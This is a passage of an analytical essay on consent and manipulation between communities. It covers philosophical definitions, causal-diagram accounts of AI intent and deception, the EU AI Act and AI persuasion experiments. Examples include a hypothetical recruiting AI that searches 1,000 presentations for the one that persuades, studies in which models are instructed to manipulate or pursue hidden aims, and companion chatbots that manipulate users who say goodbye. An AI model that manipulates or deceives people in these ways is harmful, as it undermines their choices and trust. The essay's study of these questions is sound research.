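An obvious remedy is to look at how the agreement came about, as some law already does. McJunkin (2026), a law professor at Arizona State University, notes that under the American doctrine of proximate causation, a choice made in response to force, coercion, fraud or mental impairment is not autonomous enough to make a person responsible for its results. American rape law does not similarly examine what caused a person's consent, and McJunkin asks whether it should. A list of forbidden causes would leave ordinary consent valid, but it would not cover the personality test or most of what Iceman's AI needs to do.

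The philosopher John Christman proposed a broader test in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, as long as nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. The test correctly accepts a love of music that came from a good teacher, and it excludes desires implanted by methods that would horrify the person if she knew of them. But a superintelligence could choose methods that she wouldn't mind, or first make her less inclined to object.

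Alternatively, the enforcer could examine A's behavior and ask whether A would have provided the same information, at the same time and with the same alternatives, if it had expected her to refuse. A good doctor would pass this test because she tells patients about the risks whether or not this puts them off. A's personality test would fail because A included the 30 unsuited people only to make them move. Iceman's AI would fail too. The enforcer's test allows consent to have causes, and it ignores causes that nobody arranged, such as a bad harvest or a happy childhood.

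A man who waits for a moonlit evening to propose marriage also fails the test, as do most advertisers and preachers. The enforcer can't void all those agreements, but it could reserve the test for cases where the stakes are high and the other side has unusual power to predict the answer. Medical ethics already works somewhat like this, with stricter requirements for consent when the procedure is risky or the doctor has a conflict of interest. A recruiter that has simulated a thousand conversations with someone and picked one that ends in "yes" has left her very little to decide, whereas a suitor who hopes moonlight will help still doesn't know what she will say.

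In such cases, someone with no interest in the answer could supply the information and choose the date. The enforcer is the natural candidate when community A recruits from community B, but a poor one when it wants the communities to agree to a change in its own rules, because it can predict their answers better than anyone.

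## Definitions of manipulation

A framework rule against manipulation would have to cover ways of winning agreement without force or threats, but still allow ordinary persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics someone might try after their arguments have failed, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, sulking and making the other person doubt their own judgment. All ten could reasonably count as manipulation. But wearing a good suit to an interview is also neither an argument nor a threat, and hardly anyone would call it manipulative.

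Two cases cause trouble for most definitions of manipulation. The first is Anne Barnhill's, retold by the philosopher Michael Klenk in *(Online) Manipulation*. Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he says things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He wants her to feel extremely guilty and thinks she ought to. She does, and she cancels the trip. Mike has been open about what he wants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the second case, in which someone keeps a traveller off a plane by telling him about real recent crashes.

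### Bypassing reason

Many writers say that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this definition fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message flashed too fast to notice makes someone buy a drink, but it misses almost everything else. It excludes the cases of Janice, who thinks about her parents' fear and decides not to cause it, and the traveller, who reasons from the crashes to the danger of flying.

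If we loosened the definition to cover any non-rational influence, it would include gruesome photographs on cigarette packets and wearing a suit to a job interview. We could also stretch "reason" to include fitting emotions, so that an appeal to fear is acceptable when there is something to be afraid of. But then we would need a way to decide which emotional appeals are fitting, which the definition was supposed to provide.

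Some influence on people's reasoning is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose it when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of such nudges argue that since no wording is neutral, the surgeon may as well pick the helpful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for his job out of the door just as it closes.

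### Noggle's ideals

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello on this definition by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The true stories about plane crashes also count as manipulation, because the speaker draws far more of the traveller's attention to crashes than such rare events deserve.

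In Noggle's account, the ideals that count are the influencer's own. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers it the most significant account of that kind. Under this account, Mike isn't manipulating Janice, because he thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. Similarly, a preacher from A who believes in hell and terrifies a woman in B with descriptions of it isn't manipulating her, because he thinks he is giving her a true belief and a fitting fear. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use objective ideals instead. With objective ideals, the enforcer would have to decide whether hell exists before it could tell whether the preacher had broken a rule.

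Noggle's definition also doesn't easily account for pressure. A teenager can nag a parent into buying a new phone without causing any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to every influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgment. But a parent who gives in may have correctly judged that buying the phone is better than another month of nagging, and so made no mistake.

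### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) argues that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This distinguishes manipulation from coercion, since a robber needs his victim to know about the gun. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in people's decision-making.

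The definition fits an experiment that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in *Manipulation*. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts themselves, and the same was true of negative posts, though few users could have guessed why their mood had changed.

But Janice knows exactly what her father is doing. Klenk also uses Moti Gorin's case of two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he doesn't hide his reasons. She relapses and loses the promotion. He seems to have manipulated her even though he was open about it.

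Klenk objects more generally that this definition makes whether someone acted manipulatively depend on how alert the target was. If a customer sees through a car salesman's flattery, his influence is no longer hidden, so he hasn't manipulated her. Klenk worries that this encourages governments to educate victims instead of restraining manipulators. The definition would also give A an easy defence. A could publish a full account of its recruiting methods, including how its misleading personality test works, and carry on using them.

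Another of Klenk's examples, from Krstić and Saville, shows how one community might use an obvious trick against another. In their telling, Japanese propagandists during the Second World War promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The soldiers knew the promise was false, and the propagandists were aware of this. The trick worked because white soldiers could not be sure that the African American soldiers disbelieved the promise, or what their own comrades believed. The resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the African American units.

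### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own definition, a person acts manipulatively if he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. Klenk first called this "careless influence", but found that "careless" made readers imagine lazy people instead of clever schemers. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls it the indifference view.

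This works well for software that nobody intended to be manipulative. Suppose a platform tests thousands of notifications and keeps whichever ones bring people back most often. It may not be deceiving anyone, and its designers may not know why a particular notification works. But the platform selects notifications without considering whether people have any reason to come back.

Klenk accepts that his definition is very broad, and he allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. Parents of young children often use whatever method works to get them to put their shoes on, because the children don't yet understand reasons. Klenk counts this as manipulation and says that manipulation is often permissible. An enforcer that banned everything his definition covers would therefore forbid much of family life.

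Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator, but the case is harder for his account than he admits. Mike may sincerely think that Janice's parents' fear is a reason for her to stay at home, and that he is making her see it. He is indifferent only if he would have said the same things without believing this. A superintelligence might be able to find out whether he would have, but Janice probably can't. The preacher who believes in hell could also defend himself by saying that he sincerely believes in the reason he is giving.

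### A fair chance to deliberate

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) changes this to influence that "does not respect" that capacity. In Sunstein's popular summary, *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, the worry is influence that denies us "a fair shot at making deliberate choices".

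A hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night but leaves out $90 in compulsory fees denies its guests that fair chance. The definition also seems to cover selective truths. One of Sunstein's test cases is a campaign advertisement that plays terrifying music while quoting an opponent accurately but out of context.

It is less clear whether the definition covers open guilt trips. In another of Sunstein's test cases, a father urges his adult son to visit, saying that he raised him for years and may not live much longer. Everything the father says may be true, and his son can take as long as he likes to decide. Klenk objects that the definition is too broad, because many innocent influences don't engage deliberation, as when a band plays dance music to get people onto the floor.

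Shlomo Cohen concludes that no definition will work. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and getting inside someone's head, that an act can have to varying degrees. Sunstein also doubts that one definition covers every case. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), he warns that a legal right could be vague and too broad, and he would start by banning particular practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment. His Guardian article, *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), describes the worst cases as those in which people unknowingly commit themselves to terms they would refuse if they knew everything.

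The enforcer could copy this approach and cancel the charter clause that gives A a harbour in fifty years, if the settlers had not noticed the clause and would have refused it. But the ban would not cover the preacher, Mike or the colleague with the drinks. Sunstein thinks lawmakers should be cautious about extending the right into politics, and relations between communities are mostly political.

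### Incentive and intention on a diagram

Carroll and colleagues examine four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might include. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if it acts as though it were planning how the influence will serve some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how it is trying to change them, and harmful if it leaves them worse off than some baseline.

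Suppose A uses an AI system to recruit a woman from B. The causal diagram has two routes:

X → S → C → R

X → H → C → R

X is what the system does, S is the woman's state of mind, H is whether a house is ready for her, C is whether she moves, and R is the system's reward. A system has an incentive to control S if some path leads from its action through S to its reward. The first route is such a path, so this system has an incentive to change her mind. But an honest recruiter has the same kind of incentive, and so does software that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn. The test also doesn't show that the system will act on its incentive.

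To test whether a system intends an outcome, we need to know what it would do if that outcome were guaranteed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates a definition that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues had developed. In the example, a defender may be strong or weak, and an attacker sees only whether it defends or retreats. Since the defender is rarely weak, it does best by always defending, and the attacker stays away. If the attacker were certain to stay away whatever the defender did, the defender would honestly retreat when weak. So when it defends while weak, it is bluffing with the intention of preventing an attack.

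Now let the recruiting system earn 10 if the woman moves, and let it choose one of three approaches. A plain leaflet costs nothing and gives a 20 per cent chance that she moves. A flattering video costs 1 and raises the chance to 50 per cent by changing her state of mind. Sending the leaflet and preparing a house also costs 1, and raises the chance to 40 per cent. If her mind were already as the video would leave it, the leaflet alone would give a 50 per cent chance, and adding the house would make it 70 per cent. The expected rewards, after costs, are:

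| Approach | Normal reward | If her mind were already changed | If effects on her mind did not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Video | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Leaflet and house | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The system normally sends the video but would not send it if her mind were already changed, so it intends to change her mind. This intent is not enough to show manipulation, because a truthful video could give the same figures.

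Deception requires more, since Ward and colleagues define it as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. The video is deceptive if it convinces the viewer that the winters in A are mild and the system doesn't believe this. The stories about plane crashes are deceptive if the speaker intends them to convince the traveller that flying is more dangerous than driving, and knows it isn't. Mike doesn't deceive Janice, because her parents really will be afraid.

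*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes removing the incentive instead of detecting its results. The designers first mark some things, such as political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what we want for them and easy to influence them badly. They then train the system on an objective that ignores any reward it would gain through its effect on those things. In the last column of the table, the system no longer has a reason to send the video, so it prepares a house instead.

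The system may still change the woman's mind as a side effect. The method assumes her beliefs are stable enough that influence with no systematic aim does no great damage. Designers must also decide which parts of her mind are delicate and what state it would naturally have been in. Carroll and colleagues point out that these choices are political. If B's members would have become more hostile to A without the system, someone has to decide whether that hostility is the natural state to protect.

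The second route causes a different problem. If H stood for whether B's road to market is open, the system could raise its reward by blocking the road, and none of the gain would come through its effect on the woman's mind. The political scientist William Riker called this kind of strategy "structuring the world so you can win". Blocking the road may count as coercion or unfair dealing, but a safeguard that covers only her beliefs and desires will not prevent it.

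Covertness is difficult to read from the diagram because it depends on whether the woman knows about the arrow from X to S. We could ask her, but she may be wrong, and the question may prompt her to say yes.

### Definitions in use

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

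Before the Act was final, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) suggested identifying purposefully manipulative techniques by their incentives, intent and covertness. Intent is hard to prove. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses inferring it from the designers, the product or the user, or relying on foreseeable harm, as the law of negligence does. Proving intent matters less because the Act refers to "effect". Under the European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, the ban can also cover a system that has learned to manipulate people without its provider intending it.

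Because the ban requires significant harm, it doesn't cover most advertising. Between communities, this requirement would revive an old dispute about what counts as harm, because B's elders may think that losing one's faith is the worst thing that can happen to anyone, while A's preachers think they are rescuing people.

Anthropic gave its Claude models a different test in the constitution it published in January 2026. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses, and should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic treats this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

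Discomfort about disclosing one's methods is a useful warning to an agent that already wants to behave well. It would be a poor legal test for A's recruiters, since a zealot may be comfortable disclosing anything he does for the cause, and Mike was comfortable too. A kind host might also fail the test if he flatters a nervous guest to put her at ease and doesn't want to explain this to her.

Google DeepMind defines harmful manipulation by what a model can do. In September 2025 the company added it to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. Roughly, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm on a large scale. Persuasion experiments can provide evidence of this capability. The enforcer could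 use a similar threshold to decide which of A's systems to inspect, but could not use it to tell whether a particular conversation was manipulative.

### Would she endorse it?

We could call an influence manipulative if the person influenced would not endorse it on reflection. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social media company might ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The standard then comes from the users, so the enforcer doesn't have to judge whether a religious belief, such as the belief in hell, is true.

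An endorsement test for manipulation becomes circular when the influence changes what the person endorses. Suppose A's preacher uses fear to convert a woman who used to hate being frightened into agreement. His sermon fails the test if she still hates being frightened this way, but he can pass by changing her more thoroughly, so that she believes fear is a gift from God and endorses the sermon.

We could ask for her approval beforehand instead. But a man who despises his neighbours would probably refuse an invitation that would lead him to like them, and it seems wrong to let him block the change because of the prejudice it would remove. Requiring approval both before and after would at least rule out forced conversions that leave people grateful. But A's recruiters could still meet this requirement by gradually moving from supper invitations to choir to festivals. Suppose the woman's attachment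 to B is 10 on some scale, and that from any point she would accept a change of 1 but not a change of 5. Ten changes of 1, each with her approval before and after, would bring her to 0.

The enforcer could judge the whole process by what the woman would have thought of it at the start. This would stop the recruiters, but it would also count ten years of sensible conversations with a friend from A as manipulation if she would have been horrified at the start to learn where they led.

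Philosophers often improve such tests by imagining ideal reflection, in which the person is calm, well informed and free from manipulation. But including that last condition in a definition of manipulation would make it circular. The enforcer could instead rely on values that the influence hasn't changed. If A's films changed her opinion of A's houses but not her opinion of dishonesty, the enforcer could ask her whether the films were honest. That works for an advertisement, but a conversion may not leave enough of her old values to judge it by.

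### A persuader who knows the answer

Suppose that A's recruiting system can predict exactly how the woman will respond to anything it presents. The enforcer allows it only fair presentations, with true statements, sound arguments, fitting emotions and nothing important left out. There are still many of these, because the system can choose the order, the examples and the time of day. Suppose there are 1,000, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of persuading her. The chance that at least one will work is:

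1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.99996

A human recruiter who picked one without knowing her response would fail 99 times in 100. The system almost certainly has one that would succeed and can identify it.

The system hasn't bypassed her reason, since she follows every argument, and it hasn't made her beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of Noggle's ideals. It also doesn't need to hide anything. It can tell her that it chose these words because they would persuade her, as long as it has checked that she will still agree after hearing this. A stricter rule could require it to add that she would have stayed at home after any of about 990 other fair presentations.

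Klenk's definition works better at first, because it covers a system that searches for whatever works, indifferent to her reasons. But the system could first discard every presentation that doesn't reveal reasons, then pick the most effective one left. It would no longer be indifferent, so the definition wouldn't apply, but she would still agree.

Under Sunstein's definition, it is unclear whether she had a fair chance to deliberate, since the result was certain before she began. Being predictable doesn't by itself make her less free. An old friend may know that she will refuse to sell her grandmother's ring, and the decision is still hers. But the friend can't choose her answer, whereas the system could have got either answer by choosing different words.

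Hal Ashton's basic definition of intent, a formal test that Carroll and colleagues discuss, requires that a system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. A perfect predictor foresees every result, so almost any change in the woman that benefits the system would count as intended, including what she learns from an honest lesson. Path-specific objectives would remove the system's reason to search for persuasive words. But a system that gains nothing by changing minds would not be useful as a missionary, so A would have to use people to preach instead.

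The enforcer could protect her by predicting what share of fair presentations would lead her to say yes. Someone who really wants to move might agree after 900 of the 1,000, whereas this woman would agree after about 10. A rule could require a yes to more than half. A and B would then argue about which presentations belong on the list, but A could no longer win just by finding a rare one that persuades her.

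The same problem arises if she asks the enforcer for advice. It could predict how she would respond to every possible answer, and to silence, so even saying nothing would influence her. It could instead pick at random among the fair ways of presenting its answer, before predicting her response to any of them. She might still be unlucky in what she heard, but the enforcer would not have chosen it for its effect on her.

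## What persuasion experiments measure

If the enforcer could detect manipulation with an instrument, it would rely less on a disputed definition. Researchers have tried measuring how much a conversation changes what people believe or do, and counting the manipulative tactics in its transcript. The size of the change can show which methods influence people most, and so how much influence a given rule would still allow. It can't identify manipulation by itself, because an honest lesson and a lie may have equally large effects.

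### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

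The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on full pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
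| AI systems | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by about 4 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly a debater's message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

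The enforcer could therefore weaken A's AI missionaries by limiting how fast they write, a rule that would be easy to apply and wouldn't require defining manipulation. But the slowed AI still matched some of the world's best debaters, and A could assign one to every member of B at once.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. An honest fundraiser ought to do the same, provided the facts are right, and it worked three times as well as the professionals' methods, so great persuasive power is poor evidence of manipulation.

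### More claims, fewer of them true

An earlier and much larger study had already suggested that AI's persuasiveness comes from factual claims. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points.

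The same team built a crude version of the recruiting system that picks the best of 1,000 presentations. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of belief, then used it at each turn to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models, but only about 0.6 to that of commercial ones. Present systems are evidently still far from predicting what a particular woman in B will say. Although the team had not asked for false claims, the selection also lowered the share of accurate claims in the open-source models' conversations by about 2 percentage points.

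Accuracy fell in conditions that made the AI more persuasive. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of human professionals, judged 81 per cent of all claims accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 per cent when it was told to rely on facts and 78 per cent under other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy would move people by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average persuasive conversation.

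False claims don't seem to account for much of the persuasion. When the researchers told a large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all the conditions, false claims gave no detectable advantage after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They may be mostly a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

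Listeners were poor at detecting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

### What a truth requirement would remove

Suppose the enforcer deleted every false claim from the most persuasive kind of conversation. Of 22.1 claims, about 6.6 would go and 15.5 would stay:

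22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

At 0.3 points per claim, the deletion would reduce the AI's 15.9 points by about 2. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies, which doesn't prove that each claim adds that much. The real loss might be smaller, because A's system could replace the deleted claims with true ones.

A truth requirement reduces persuasion much more when the conclusion is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories but became far less effective when told to give only accurate information. Correcting the falsehoods afterwards also reversed the effect. The requirement likely matters more here because someone arguing for a new tax can cite plenty of true evidence, while someone falsely claiming that B's council poisons the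 wells can cite very little. A truth rule would thus protect B from slander but would hardly slow A's recruiters if life in A is comfortable. It would also permit the man who keeps a traveller off a plane with stories of real crashes.

Requiring A to disclose that its missionaries are machines would probably not make them much less persuasive either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But those labels revealed only who had written the message, and a recruiter may also be hiding what he wants.

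### Labelling the tactics

Researchers who study manipulation directly need to decide which conversations contain it. A Google DeepMind team did this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the hidden goal of arguing for one side of a public policy debate, one of two investment funds, or one of two health supplements. They told some copies of the model to use manipulative tactics and told others not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the AI.

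The team looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear;
- appeals to guilt;
- maligning an out-group;
- making people doubt the information around them;
- making people doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

Several of these definitions leave unresolved the disputes they were meant to settle. An appeal to fear, for instance, involves "exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones", so a preacher who believes in hell is as hard to classify as before. The definition of maligning includes laying blame unfairly, and judging whether blame is unfair requires a view about who deserves it.

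Another AI model did the labelling, and the team checked its labels against people's. On clear examples, the model agreed with the experts about 95 per cent of the time. On a set chosen to include borderline cases, it matched human labels 57 per cent of the time. Domain experts then labelled a few of the difficult cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts' agreement with the model was 0.15. Their agreement with ordinary people was −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

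Other projects reported better agreement, though it was still limited. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students read dialogues and marked whether each contained manipulation and of what kind. Their agreement was 0.43 on a similar scale. They found shaming fairly easy to recognise but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence, perhaps because a false denial can look like a true one. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 conversations from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to only 6 of them, but their scores tended to be close, and their agreement was 0.61. In *CogManip* (2026), some people's total scores ranged from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's were mostly between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for such differences in how the scale was used, the human and AI scores had a correlation of 0.46.

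The usual remedy is to take a majority vote or train an AI judge on examples. Either would give the enforcer consistent labels, but a consistent judge can repeat the same contestable decision many times. The AI judge would presumably be harder on A's preachers if B's people had labelled the examples than if A's people had.

Narrower descriptions should help. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers said goodbye to chatbots on six companion apps and collected 1,200 replies. Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six types, including implying that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left and carrying on as though the user hadn't said goodbye. Almost anyone can check whether a chatbot ignored a goodbye. A framework rule could similarly forbid A's recruiters to continue after someone asks them to stop, without defining manipulation.

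### Whether the tactics work

Counting tactics is less useful if the count does not predict how people respond, and in the policy experiments it did not seem to. The AI judge found at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies from models told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other models. About 49 per cent of initially opposed participants changed sides after talking with the models told to manipulate, compared with 46 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups of models also did not differ significantly in how many participants signed a petition or gave money. Both did better than the cards, which changed the minds of 31 per cent.

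In the health experiments, by contrast, 55 per cent of participants who had preferred the other supplement switched when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41 per cent when it had no such instructions and 46 per cent after reading the cards. The instructions clearly made some difference, but Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused it.

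Results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to adopt the AI's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to adopt it where the AI maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt mainly when people are already resisting it, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) also casts doubt on counting tactics. Its 233 participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One agent served the user's interests, another had a hidden aim, and the third had a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. The agent with only a hidden aim could sway people as effectively as the one with both. A rule against listed tactics would not have covered that agent, but a rule requiring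 recruiters to state their aims would. The trial did not test whether stating the aim would have weakened the agent's influence.

These results don't show whether the tactics harm people. Google DeepMind's team could not ethically harm its participants, so it measured changes of belief and small commitments of money instead. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so someone who switched from one supplement to another was no worse off. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as wrong in itself because it undermines people's ability to reason. That may be correct, but it is a moral judgment that the experiments could not have tested.

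### From a conversation to a conversion

Most of these studies measure opinions, while B's elders are more worried about people leaving. Changing people's opinions and getting them to leave may take different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Getting people to plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.

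Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas signatures rose mainly among people who already did. If the same holds for migration, A could get its sympathisers in B to leave without changing any of their beliefs, and a rule that protected only beliefs would not apply.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants got a new bonus to donate from after about four and a half months, and any increase in giving among those who had talked with the AI could have been due to chance. One conversation probably won't convert many people to a new way of life. But A's missionaries can come back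 every day, and these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Participants had also agreed to take part and were paid to pay attention, whereas a farmer in B might close the door after the first sentence. But the persuaders were strangers, while a missionary who has lived in B for ten years may have earned people's trust.

A and the enforcer also cannot assume that people in B will respond as people elsewhere do. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A might therefore learn little about a recruiting system's effect in B by testing it on its own citizens.

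The experiments also assigned individuals at random, so they measured the AI's effect on a person whose family and neighbours mostly had not talked to it. If A's system talked to everybody in B, a woman who was not persuaded by her own conversation might still change her mind because her sister had. To measure that indirect effect, researchers would have to assign whole communities at random and track them for years.

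## Proselytism and foreign influence

Courts have long had to decide which methods of conversion are lawful. Article 18(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion of their choice. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1993 that this covers force, criminal penalties, and policies that restrict schooling, medical care or jobs to make people convert or to stop them. Under a similar framework rule, A could not reserve its hospital for converts, and B could not dismiss a teacher for joining A's religion. But Article 18(2) does not mention gifts, lies or very skilful arguments, which cause most of the disputes.

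### Witness and improper proselytism

Greece had a much broader rule. A 1938 law passed under the dictator Ioannis Metaxas made it a crime to try to undermine the beliefs of someone of another religion by inducements, material help or fraud, or by taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

*Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman whom the police had arrested more than sixty times for spreading the beliefs of the Jehovah's Witnesses. In March 1986 he and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki in Crete and talked to her for ten or fifteen minutes about pacifism and the Bible. Her husband, the cantor at an Orthodox church, told the police. A Greek appeal court upheld Kokkinakis's conviction partly because he had analysed Scripture so skilfully that Kyriakaki could not challenge him.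 She testified that the visit had not influenced her beliefs.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to three that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion. It held that this freedom includes trying to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the right to change religion would mean little. The Court distinguished bearing Christian witness from improper proselytism, which could include offering material or social advantages, putting pressure on people in distress, violence or brainwashing, but it declined to define the term further. Greece lost because its courts had repeated the words of the statute without showing what Kokkinakis had done wrong.

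The Court also held that published Greek decisions made the law clear enough to follow, but those decisions were not very consistent. Greek judges had convicted people for promising refugees housing, offering a scholarship, or giving free booklets to "illiterate peasants", but in 1978 they ruled that being an illiterate peasant was not enough to make someone naive.

Two judges in the majority wanted to go further. Judge Martens argued that a state must be neutral about religion, so it has no standard for telling proper conversion from improper, and should prosecute only ordinary crimes such as assault. Judge Pettiti objected that the law let the state assess a citizen's weakness in order to punish whoever had talked to her. In dissent, Judge Valticos thought religious freedom did not include persistently trying to change other people's religion, and Judges Foighel and Loizou thought that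 teaching a religion had to be open and free of false pretexts.

Kyriakaki had said she would not have let the couple in if they had told her they were Jehovah's Witnesses. Martens considered this at worst a trivial lie, but it kept her from making the one decision she was plainly able to make. If the framework rules required A's missionaries to identify themselves at the door, the enforcer could protect that decision without judging the sermon or the listener's intelligence.

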